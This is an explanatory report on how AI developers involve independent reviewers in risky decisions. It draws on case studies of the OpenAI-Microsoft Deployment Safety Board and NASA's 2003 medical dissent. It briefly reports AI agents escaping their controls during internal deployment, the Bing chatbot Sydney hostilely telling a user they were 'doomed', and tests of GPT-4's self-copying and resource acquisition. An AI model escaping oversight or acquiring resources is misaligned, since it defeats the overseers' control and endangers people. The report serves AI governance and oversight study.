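# Involving independent safety and welfare staff in high-risk decisions at AI developers

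## How a risky decision comes to be reviewed, and what makes a reviewer independent

Companies that develop advanced AI regularly make decisions that could harm people who have no part in them. A team may want to train a more capable model or turn on a new feature for some users, and it usually has good commercial reasons to do so soon. Before the work goes ahead, someone has to decide who else must approve it or at least hear about it. Hospitals, banks and space agencies have long given certain staff a formal role in dangerous decisions. AI developers are still working out their own arrangements, and laws in California and the European Union now press the largest of them to put those arrangements in writing.

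A reviewing function is a group of staff or a committee whose job is to judge the safety, health or welfare side of a decision others want to take. The trigger is the rule or judgement that determines whether they must review a decision.

### Which decisions, and which staff

Five kinds of decision matter most. One concerns the training run, the long computation that produces a model. Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise then without anyone predicting or noticing them. The risk is greatest with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

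The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff or systems use a model that has not been released to the public and may never be. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that developers now run tens of thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside their companies at any given time. The first real incidents in which such agents escaped their controls all happened in 2026 and began during internal deployment.

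Outsiders are most familiar with decisions about public release. Some releases cannot be undone, because once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy. Experiments on users get less attention. In these, a company changes how a chatbot or feed behaves for some of its users and measures the results, which can look like ordinary work to the product team.

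The last item is a legal opinion that a project needs no review. It is on the list because it can exempt any of the other four from review. The law may also be unsettled. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) is a chapter on whether, and how far, the EU's main AI law covers models that a company uses only internally.

Reviewers include safety researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, clinicians and child-safety specialists, the few employees who work on the possible welfare of AI systems, internal auditors, and committees of the board of directors. Two companies can also share a reviewing body, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with their Deployment Safety Board.

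### What a reviewer may do

Reviewers' powers differ in strength, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to look at what happens when a manager disagrees.

| Power | What the reviewer can do | What a manager who disagrees must do |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn of the decision, before or after it | Nothing |
| Advice | Give an opinion that the manager must or may hear | Hear it, at most, and then feel free to reject it |
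| Concurrence | Agree on the record; without that agreement the decision may not normally go ahead | Persuade the reviewer, or find someone senior enough to proceed without the agreement |
| Veto | Stop the decision | Accept it, since managers cannot undo a veto themselves |

A project can proceed without an adviser's reply, but if it needs a reviewer's concurrence, it has to wait until the reviewer agrees. Risk acceptance is when a named manager then chooses to go ahead despite a known risk and records that choice.

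Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, mainly distinguish the power to warn from the power to stop. They write that independent evaluators of frontier models can look and warn but cannot stop anything, and they regard a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as a mere claim. However, they do not want companies to use the number of stops as a score. They find it more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything. Their model is bank supervision, where officials send many letters and questions for every licence they withdraw, and the letters work because the bank knows it could lose its licence.

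*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes giving an independent board more than a veto over internal deployment. A team of technical and governance staff would write a report, and the board would make the final decision. Someone else would then have to review that decision, because the board would no longer be only a reviewer.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Ten earned at least half marks for explaining how they reach a go/no-go decision, but the policies as a whole did not make clear who had the final say or a veto.

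### Tests of independence

A reviewer is independent when their pay, career, budget and reporting line do not depend on the people whose decision is under review. Even strong powers are of little use if the reviewer's bonus depends on the launch. In practice, independence is a matter of who the reviewer reports to, who sets the budget, who appoints the reviewer, who can end the appointment, and what the reviewer may see without first asking the project team.

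The strictest standards for a reviewer's independence come from internal audit, the unit in a large organisation that checks whether its controls work. Under guidance from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, the board oversees the hiring and firing of the chief auditor, receives the auditor's reports, approves and funds the audit plan, and meets the auditor privately without managers present. Auditors also get unhindered access to people and data. Rosenbacke and colleagues put the test more bluntly for anyone who supervises an AI laboratory, asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They propose a pooled fund so that no laboratory pays its own supervisors.

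Access is the easiest of the five to neglect. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the material an auditor might need into four tiers: policies and organisation charts; internal reports and designs of controls; interviews and incident records; and test results, logs and code. An auditor confined to the first two tiers can confirm that a procedure exists but will struggle to find out whether anyone follows it. However, each extra person who reads the technical material in the deeper tiers adds to the risk of a leak.

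Complete separation also has drawbacks. *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) sets out the advice that David Woods, who studies safety in complex organisations, gave US Congress staff on designing a safety office. He said the office must be independent, involved in everyday decisions, informed about how work is really done, and informative to management, and he stressed that these demands conflict. An office that keeps its distance loses touch with the work and ends up compiling figures nobody uses. If it only raises objections, it discourages projects and has nothing to offer when engineers ask how to fix the problem within their deadline. Woods would give the office its own money, choose its leaders outside the normal chain of command, and assign it routine work that matters, such as setting technical standards and granting waivers. He reasoned from accident investigations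 and had no controlled comparison of designs to draw on.

The published AI policies do badly on these tests. Stelling and colleagues found that the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A company's practice can be better or worse than its policy, though. Large technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors by 2022, so a zero on internal audit may mean only that the AI policy doesn't mention them.

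### How review fails

Review can go wrong in six ways, and they call for different repairs.

The simplest reason a risky decision goes unreviewed is that nobody asks for a review. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on releases, and that some researchers suspect companies largely lack internal procedures for internal deployment.

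A review rule can also cover too little. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes such a gap in the law. Drug companies must give the US regulator detailed trial protocols before they test, whereas most duties on AI developers begin only when a system is released outside the company. A company can create the same gap in its own rules by listing triggers for review that no real project meets.

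Developers sometimes consult reviewers too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A reviewer who first hears of a model in launch week can object only to the release itself.

In other cases, reviewers get incomplete or misleading information. The people who build a model often evaluate it too, and Schuett thinks they may play down worrying results without meaning to. Reviewers may not realise that they see only what the project team chooses to show them. Making a decision after withholding facts the reviewers needed bypasses review, just as skipping a required review does.

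An override is more open, in that the manager goes ahead with a decision after the reviewers have advised against it. Managers are entitled to do this under an advisory system, and they will sometimes be right. An override becomes a failure when nobody answers the reviewers' objection, or when the answer isn't recorded.

Finally, the reviewer may approve a decision they should have rejected, because they are under pressure, lack the skill to judge it, or routinely treat reviews as a formality. This failure is hard to detect because the record shows all the required signatures.

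A veto keeps a reviewer from being overruled, but it does little about the other ways a review can fail. The veto goes unused if no one sends the decision to the reviewer, or if misleading test results make the decision look safe.

### What goes on file

Documentation rights let a reviewer see the relevant papers, put an opinion on file, and have the decision-maker record the reasons for rejecting it. Formal dissent is a stronger version, in which staff must pass a recorded disagreement to someone more senior, who must answer it. Neither stops a project, but both make it harder for a manager to say later that nobody raised the problem.

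Rosenbacke and colleagues propose making a record of each decision before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan and in what words, who made the decision, and whether it could still be stopped and undone. The outcome would be added later. A public summary would name any manager who overrode a warning, but an independent supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that a junior employee could object without being punished. If something went wrong, investigators would judge the decision by what people knew at the time. Otherwise managers would learn to avoid hard cases, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

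The same authors concede that the name on a record has no practical effect if the record can never lead to a correction or a sanction. Staff can also add an objection after a decision is made, which makes the file suggest a debate that could not have changed it. The legal opinion that a project needs no review should be kept on file, because without it nobody can later tell whether the project was deliberately exempted or the review was overlooked.

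Managers will suppress some objections raised through the normal channels. A research lead may, for example, threaten to fire an engineer who believes that a model is dangerous. Schuett suggests internal audit as a contact point for such cases, because it can take the matter to the board without going through the managers involved.

### The three lines

The three-lines model is the standard way to divide this work in corporate risk management. Most listed companies use it, and it spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The first line is the people who make the product and manage its risks. The second line helps, monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

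In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) applies the scheme to AI developers. His first line runs from the leads of individual research projects up to the executive in charge of research or products. The risk, legal and compliance teams form the second line, and internal audit forms the third, perhaps with help from an independent ethics board. He puts lawyers in the second line if they only support others, for instance by writing legal opinions, and in the first if they are responsible for compliance. That distinction is less clear when a legal opinion settles whether a review happens at all, because a lawyer whose formal role is to advise is then in effect making the decision.

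Safety researchers do not fit neatly into the scheme. Schuett thought companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. Yet they are often best able to recognise a dangerous model. Clinicians who advise a product team would most naturally count as second line, and the IIA says second-line staff are part of management and "never fully independent" of it, whatever their reporting lines.

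Internal audit avoids that problem, but to stay independent it must not take decisions that belong to management, so the most independent reviewers in the model cannot veto a particular launch. They tell the board how far it can trust what executives report, which is valuable because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for most of what they know about the company. An audit can examine whether release gates and override rules work, and Gomez and colleagues rate this kind of audit as cheaper and less disruptive than auditing the AI models themselves.

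There is little evidence that the model as a whole reduces harm. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it keeps risk down. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. The research on internal audit is somewhat better, but one of the studies he cites surveyed 37 chief auditors in Germany and measured how far managers felt that risk had fallen, rather than how far it actually had.

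### The case for strong review, and the case against

The argument for strong independent review is based on incentives. Pausing a frontier model is extremely expensive, so everyone close to the project has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Someone who gains nothing from the launch is more likely to notice if the safeguards are inadequate.

The most obvious objection to review is that it delays releases. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, and a month of review would take up more than a quarter of that. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thought an internal audit might have added weeks or months more. He thought such a delay would be good for society and possibly for the company, since a rushed launch can also hurt a company. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market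 value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The objection is strongest when a company can easily reverse its decision, and much weaker when it publishes a model's weights, because it cannot take them back.

Critics also doubt that people who do not work on a product know enough to judge it. Few people are experts in both AI and auditing, and a reviewer who cannot understand the engineers will either approve decisions without proper scrutiny or block the wrong ones. Training can provide some of the missing expertise, but it takes time.

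The remaining worry is that involving more people in a decision blurs responsibility for it. Critics of the three-lines model say that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Concurrence is especially vulnerable to this criticism because each of the two signatories can blame the other. The IIA answers that the first line remains responsible for managing risk, however many people check its work. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and require one named owner for every consequential decision, with any objections recorded alongside the owner's name.

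## OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft has been its partner since 2019, supplying money and computing power and building OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine. Because either company could release new models to the public, they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases in advance. Microsoft bypassed the safety board in 2022. OpenAI's directors also found that they could not rely on what their chief executive, Sam Altman, told them about the safety board's approvals, which was among their reasons for firing him in November 2023.

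### What the board was meant to approve

Both companies described the board in statements they prepared for a British government summit on AI safety in autumn 2023. Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021 and said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that exceeded them had to go to the board before its first release or before either company built it into a product. OpenAI (2023) said the board approved deployments by either company, and named GPT-4, released publicly in March 2023, as the first deployment to qualify for review. Neither company specified the thresholds.

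The board had at least the power of concurrence, since a qualifying release needed its approval. Neither company explained whether an executive could overrule a refusal, so the board may not have had a veto. OpenAI limited the board's role to deployment, so it had no say over earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain size.

At the start of each review, teams at the two companies documented how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks. They included the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

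Neither company named the members when it described the board, and the forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* called the details "opaque". Without the names, outsiders cannot judge how independent the members were. A joint board has the advantage that each company's members would not depend on the other company's project team for pay or promotion. But both companies stood to gain from GPT-4, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023.

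The board also depended on Microsoft's willingness to consult it. OpenAI acknowledged that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, which could therefore release a model without the board's agreement.

### The India test

In 2022, before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in an investigation of Altman, published in the *New Yorker* in April 2026 and based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the summary in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the users did not know what they were testing, Microsoft did not have the joint board's clearance, and OpenAI had advised against the test.

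A report from before the *New Yorker* investigation makes the warning more plausible. In June 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft about putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The warning in that report may have concerned the wider launch of the Bing chatbot in February 2023 rather than the Indian test.

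OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had become a director in 2018, heard about it informally. Altman had been with the directors and had not mentioned it, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which draws on an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test. That is hard to reconcile with the report that OpenAI advised against it, unless OpenAI objected and then let the matter drop. The charge that Altman failed to tell the directors does not depend on which version is correct.

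Microsoft's explanations changed. In February 2023 a *New York Times* journalist published a disturbing conversation with the new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, and reporters found complaints from India that were several months older. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That statement left open whether the tests later included GPT-4. Madhyamam Online reports that Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 without the board's approval and later confirmed that it had.

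In their statements for the British summit, Microsoft wrote that it had put several frontier models, including GPT-4, through the joint review, and OpenAI wrote that it had learned valuable lessons from the board's review of GPT-4. Neither company mentioned India when describing the board, so readers of both statements would have assumed that the board examined GPT-4 before any member of the public used it.

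The obvious defence of the test is that there is little evidence it did harm. On 23 November 2022 a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had said "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled replies that other users received in February 2023. GPT-4 may not have produced them, since Microsoft had been running older models in India under the same project. OpenAI's testing before the public launch also suggests that the risk was modest. Outside testers found that early versions of GPT-4 were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources, and that the model was poor at building working cyberattacks.

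*OpenAI #12* argues that the Indian test may have done broader harm by affecting every AI system since, because Sydney's conversations entered the text from which later models learn. This is speculative, and most of Sydney's notoriety came from the February launch, which would have happened without the test.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted much of the defence when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, reported that she did not think the model in India had posed a major risk. She was concerned about the precedent, because a company needs safety procedures that it knows people will follow, and needs them in place before its models become dangerous.

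Campbell's argument is better, because Microsoft could not use the outcome to justify a decision it had made beforehand. The board's review was meant to establish whether the test was safe, and the people in India who bore the risk had no chance to refuse it. If a review rule covers every small trial of a fairly harmless model, staff will start to treat it as a formality, but Microsoft could have asked the board to exempt small trials that had a limit on the number of users and a rule for stopping. By going ahead without the board, Microsoft gave its staff reason to think that the board's approval was optional.

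### The disputed approvals

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Hagey's account, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, calls the enhancements "somewhat controversial". Helen Toner, a director and AI policy researcher, asked for the documents, which showed that the safety board had approved only one.

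Toner's request worked because the joint board considered specific releases, and the companies' teams prepared written material for each. She could therefore check Altman's statement against the file with a simple count, without understanding how the enhancements worked or judging whether they were safe. She did need the standing to ask, which she had as a director. A junior engineer with the same suspicion might not have seen the file.

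The discrepancy does not prove that Altman lied. He could have confused features submitted to the safety board with features it had approved, and the summaries of Hagey's account contain no claim that OpenAI released the other two without approval. Even an honest mistake would have been serious for the directors, because they relied on the chief executive to tell them whether safety checks had taken place, and he had been wrong about two of the three features.

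Toner was harsher in a May 2024 podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024). She alleged that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, and argued that they therefore could not oversee those processes properly.

Her method of asking for papers can expose a false claim that a review took place, but a team that skips the review leaves no file to request. That may be why the directors needed an employee to tell them about India. A director can catch both problems by asking for a list of everything the company has released or tested on outsiders and a list of everything the reviewers have approved, then looking for items that appear only on the first. Someone outside the project teams would have to compile the list of releases.

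### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyer's denial

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. According to Hagey's account, relayed in *OpenAI #12*, Altman had told chief technology officer Mira Murati that the legal department considered a joint safety review unnecessary for this model. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who replied that he had not said so.

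Murati later gave the core of this account under oath, in a video deposition that lawyers played at the Musk trial in May 2026. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. The name GPT-4 Turbo comes from Hagey. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also used it when he asked an expert witness about the episode, according to Piedmont Exedra's court report.

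These accounts are not fully independent, because the published story and the testimony may both go back to Murati. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had collected dozens of examples of alleged dishonesty by Altman, and most of his supporting evidence was screenshots from Murati's workplace messages. *OpenAI #12* suggests that Murati was also an important source for Hagey. The lawyer's denial carries more weight, since he was in the best position to know what advice he had given.

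Even so, this could have been an innocent misunderstanding. A lawyer might remark in conversation that an update to an approved model probably doesn't count as a new one, and a busy chief executive might hear that as a ruling. A two-line email from the lawyer would have made clear whether it was one.

Exempting GPT-4 Turbo is hard to reconcile with the rule as the companies described it. GPT-4 was above the threshold, and OpenAI presented GPT-4 Turbo as an improvement on it, so the new model should have been above the threshold too. This was also the model's first release, and Microsoft had said that a first release was a time for review. The unpublished rules may have contained an exception for new versions of approved models, and thezvi thinks leaving the board out was "not crazy" in this instance. He objects instead that Altman misreported what the lawyer thought.

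### Who should decide that a review is unnecessary

A lawyer who rules that a model is exempt in effect takes the decision away from the reviewers, who may never learn that there was a question. An executive who says a lawyer made that ruling can do the same. Murati could not tell from Altman's statement whether the legal team had studied the question or had never heard of it. She found out only because she asked, and a less senior employee might not have dared to check what the chief executive said.

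It is also doubtful that the question was mainly legal. A lawyer can tell from the agreement between the two companies whether "first release" includes a new version of an old model, but the people who test that version have to determine whether it is above a capability threshold. Microsoft described discovering a model's capabilities as part of the board's review, so exempting a model because it is not capable enough assumes a result that the review is supposed to produce.

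Chief executives are a poor choice to make this judgement because they usually want the launch to go ahead. An in-house lawyer is a better choice, but works for the same company and normally advises executives, who then pass the advice on in their own words. The reviewers have the strongest claim to make the judgement, because they know what their rule is for and have the least reason to read it narrowly.

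Letting reviewers define their own remit carries a different risk, which is that they may extend it to everything. At OpenAI, it would also have allowed Microsoft's representatives to delay small updates to a partner's products. A sensible compromise would be for the lawyer to write the opinion and for the board to receive a copy a few days before the release, so that any member could require the board to review the model. Most updates would go through without discussion, and only disputed ones would be delayed.

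The opinion has to be in writing for this to work. It should identify the exact version of the model, the rule, the facts the lawyer relied on and the person who asked for the opinion. The version matters because engineers keep changing a model until it ships, and an opinion about the September version may not hold for the November one. The lawyer should also send the opinion directly to whoever must act on it, so that nobody depends on an executive's paraphrase.

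Lawyers may resist putting their opinions in writing, because anything they write could surface in a later lawsuit. That would be a reason to limit the document to the conclusion and the facts behind it. A written opinion can be read and challenged by people other than the executive who wanted it, though writing it down does not guarantee that it is sound.

Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board of directors cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. He was a witness for Musk's side, paid $1,500 an hour, and his opinion rested on facts that Molo still had to prove. During cross-examination, a lawyer for Microsoft suggested that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he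 did not need to know about it to judge a board's responsibilities. He was right about this, because recognizing that an executive has misreported legal advice takes no technical knowledge.

### The directors lose trust

The directors voted on 16 November 2023 to remove Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their concerns went well beyond the joint board. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in 2022 without warning them, and they were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Murati had complained about how he managed people. *OpenAI #12* treats the allegation that Altman falsely told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board of directors as sufficient reason on its own to remove him.

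The dealings with the joint board fit the same pattern and bore directly on the directors' job. McCauley testified in her own video deposition that the nonprofit's structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed. By late 2023, she said, they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati described a similar experience among the executives. In testimony quoted by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

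OpenAI also describes the firing as a matter of trust. Fortune (2024) reported that an outside law firm reviewed the events and attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, and that he rejoined the board in March 2024. Safety was still part of the dispute, because the directors doubted Altman's word on whether safety reviews had happened, among other things, though they were probably not reacting to a dangerous product.

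The directors' case for the firing collapsed within days because they would not explain it. Much of their evidence had come from Murati, and according to *OpenAI #12* they kept quiet largely to protect her. Executives, including Murati, threatened to quit unless the directors justified the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and the directors gave in. The directors may have had one piece of evidence that would not have exposed Murati, since Toner had discovered the disputed GPT-4 approvals by asking for documents. Publishing a short description of that discrepancy might have given staff a concrete reason for the firing, but it might also have revealed confidential business with Microsoft.

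The Musk trial made much of this public, although the case was about something else. Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission. His lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility on the stand, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor of Musk's own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI may well be right about Musk's motives, but that does not refute Murati's evidence.

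Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a debate about AI safety, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. The main dispute was whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so a verdict would not establish what the lawyer had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats after Altman's return. Campbell testified that when the new directors arrived, she worried that they did not have the same kind of safety experience as the people they replaced. OpenAI has created other safety committees since the board changed.

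## NASA's medical and safety officers and the decision to fly

Before NASA sends people into space, it asks its engineers, doctors and safety specialists to certify that the mission is ready. Much of this system dates from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, which killed fourteen astronauts. Medical officers now have their own chain of command, and project managers do not control their funding. Managers can still launch over the medical officers' objections, as they did in October 2003.

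### What the shuttle inquiries found

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. The evening before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had warned NASA in a conference call that cold weather could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the warning. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. At two NASA centres, safety staff reported to the managers whose work they had to check.

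Safety staff attended the important meetings during Columbia's last flight. Foam had struck the shuttle's wing at launch, and while the crew was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety representatives had mostly gone along with the managers' analysis, and that their offices depended on the shuttle programme for money. Managers were also hurrying to finish a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. *Shuttle Fleet's Safe Return to Flight Is Key to Space Station Progress* (2003), a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, notes that the board blamed such schedule pressure for part of the danger.

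The board proposed an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and alone could grant waivers from them. Headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, so its staff would gain nothing from an on-time launch. NASA eventually divided the role among three technical authorities, for engineering, safety, and health and medicine.

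### Two officials refuse to sign

The board reported in late August 2003. Two weeks later, doctors and environmental specialists at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston met to decide whether they could support sending a new crew, Expedition 8, to the space station. NASA had grounded the remaining shuttles, cut station crews to two people and come to rely on small Russian craft, which had little room to carry replacement equipment up or bring air and water samples back.

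Most of the specialists' instruments had failed. According to SpaceRef's *Minutes from the Space and Life Sciences Directorate* (2003), the analysers for organic compounds in the air and organic carbon in the water no longer worked, nor did either unit of a radiation monitor with an alarm. The exercise machines, which slow the loss of bone and muscle in weightlessness, only partly worked. The station did not meet 47 medical requirements. Nigel Packham, an environmental specialist, told the meeting that his colleagues had assessed each of 207 hazardous items on board separately but could not analyse how they might react with one another.

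The group settled on "no go" because too much was unknown, though some members hesitated. One member said that a "no go" usually meant something was wrong with the spacecraft, and asked for a fuller explanation. Jeff Davis, who led the directorate, asked whether they were telling him to bring the current crew home that day. Nobody wanted to leave the station empty. The group also planned to discuss the chain of command for medical decisions with Davis, and talked about who would make the final decision on an evacuation.

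These reviewers were involved early. Davis planned to take their position to William Gerstenmaier, the station's programme manager, that same afternoon, more than five weeks before the launch. They raised it again at a readiness review around 24 September. Nitza Cintron, head of the space medicine office, and William Langdoc, head of the office for living conditions and environment, declined to certify that the mission was ready. China Daily's *NASA experts oppose space station mission* (2003) quotes the dissent they signed instead, which warned of "the continued degradation" of monitoring, health and exercise equipment. *NASA experts opposed latest station mission* (2003) adds that staff had reported problems with a defibrillator.

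Headquarters held its own flight readiness review on 2 October and cleared the flight after about six hours. Another air analyser then became unreliable, so Gerstenmaier called everyone together again just before launch. The crew, Michael Foale and Alexander Kaleri, left for the station on 18 October.

### Why the managers went ahead

Managers were afraid to leave the station empty. Gerstenmaier told reporters that it could deteriorate if certain parts failed with nobody aboard to replace them (SpaceRef, *Transcript of NASA Press Conference 23 October 2003 (part 1)*, 2003). Mail & Guardian reported a more serious fear, that the station could spin out of control.

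Managers also thought they could reverse the decision. The contaminants that worried the specialists would cause harm slowly, and the crew could leave in the Soyuz capsule docked to the station. Gerstenmaier said his job was to notice a decline early enough to bring the crew home on an ordinary landing. Langdoc said he had understood the certificate to cover the whole stay of more than six months as well as the launch, and he could not vouch for that. His objection was compatible with the managers' reasoning, because they needed to believe only that the crew could safely start the stay.

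Their evidence that the air was clean was weaker. William Readdy, NASA's head of spaceflight, told a Senate hearing on 29 October 2003 that earlier measurements were normal, that Russian monitors showed nothing unusual and that the crew felt well, according to the printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The International Space Station* (2016). But Packham had told the September meeting that the Russian air data lacked acceptable quality control and seemed to contain large random errors. Feeling well is also weak evidence that trace chemicals are not building up over months. An unnamed medical official told the press that astronauts had suffered headaches, dizziness and trouble thinking clearly. Cintron replied that crews had always reported vague symptoms and that nothing linked these to the station's air.

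The dispute became public on 23 October, when the *Washington Post* reported it. That day, NASA put Cintron and Langdoc on a call with reporters, alongside the manager whose launch they had opposed. Both said they knew of no imminent danger and praised managers for listening. They may well have meant it, but it would have been hard to say anything else on that call.

Sean O'Keefe, NASA's Administrator, had told the *Post* that the dissenters were now "quite comfortable" with how managers were handling their concerns. Reporters asked the dissenters whether they would sign today. Cintron said her flight surgeons supported keeping the crew in orbit. Langdoc was comfortable with continuing but said, according to SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference 23 October 2003 (part 2)* (2003), that the ability to sustain the whole stay "still is up in the air". He also said that once the programme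 makes a launch decision, "we don't vote again".

Readdy told the senators that the process had worked, with dissent and resolution "at the lower levels". That is partly fair, since the objections led managers to bring more samples home, plan replacement equipment and set up a team to look for further fixes over the next 12 to 18 months. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count these changes in the reviewers' favour, because the challenge produced them without stopping anything. Foale also knew about the dispute, unlike the Bing users in India who tested GPT-4. He told reporters from orbit that the two officials had explained their concerns to him, VOA reported. But the disagreement was not fully resolved, because one of the dissenters still lacked the data he had asked for.

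Foale and Kaleri completed their stay and landed safely in April 2004. The specialists had said that they would not be able to tell in time if the crew fell ill, but they had never predicted that this would happen, so the safe return does not settle who was right.

Three years later, much more senior officials objected. In June 2006, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted "no go" on launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. Both then accepted the launch because the crew could shelter on the space station and wait for a rescue flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. Their position was coherent, since damage to the shuttle would no longer necessarily kill the astronauts, but the launch also shows that a "no go"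 from NASA's most senior safety and engineering reviewers did not bind the agency.

### How the medical chain of command works

NASA (2025) set out the duties and powers of the Health and Medical Technical Authority in a directive that took effect on 13 August 2025. The directive replaced rules from 2020 and expired on 13 August 2026. It is unclear which rules apply now, and an undated policy list on NASA's website still names the 2020 rules. The 2025 directive is still the best recent guide to the system's design.

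The chief health and medical officer, a physician who advises the Administrator, heads NASA's medical authority. The engineering and safety authorities delegate their powers through the directors of NASA's centres, who have their own missions to deliver. The chief health and medical officer bypasses the directors and delegates to physicians at certain centres. The physician at Johnson covers human spaceflight and appoints a health and performance officer, who need not be a doctor, for each spaceflight programme. A memorandum records every delegation, so anyone can trace an officer's authority back to the Administrator.

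The directive gives the amount of medical practice in the work as the reason for the physician-to-physician link. The link also means that a programme's health officer who is pressured by a launch manager can appeal to a doctor who does not work for that manager. Funding also comes from outside the programmes, which addresses the Columbia board's criticism of safety offices funded from the shuttle budget.

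The separation is incomplete, however. Centre directors still appoint the physicians at their centres, although the chief must agree to each appointment, and they supply staff to carry out the centre's medical plan. The strictest test of independence is who appoints and who pays. By that test, NASA's arrangement is good but leaves the centre directors some influence.

### Which decisions go to the chief

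The directive lets a programme's health officer decide alone on changes that don't increase the risk to people. The officer must tell the Johnson physician and the chief about the decision, which NASA calls "decide and inform". Any change that increases the risk goes to the chief, who would have too much paperwork if every change went to headquarters.

So the most important judgement is whether a change raises the risk at all, and the directive gives it to the health officer. A project manager who thinks a new cabin filter is just as good as the old one cannot settle the matter by saying so. This is the arrangement that OpenAI lacked in the case of GPT-4 Turbo. (A separate officer decides whether a planned test on NASA staff needs approval from a review board for human research.)

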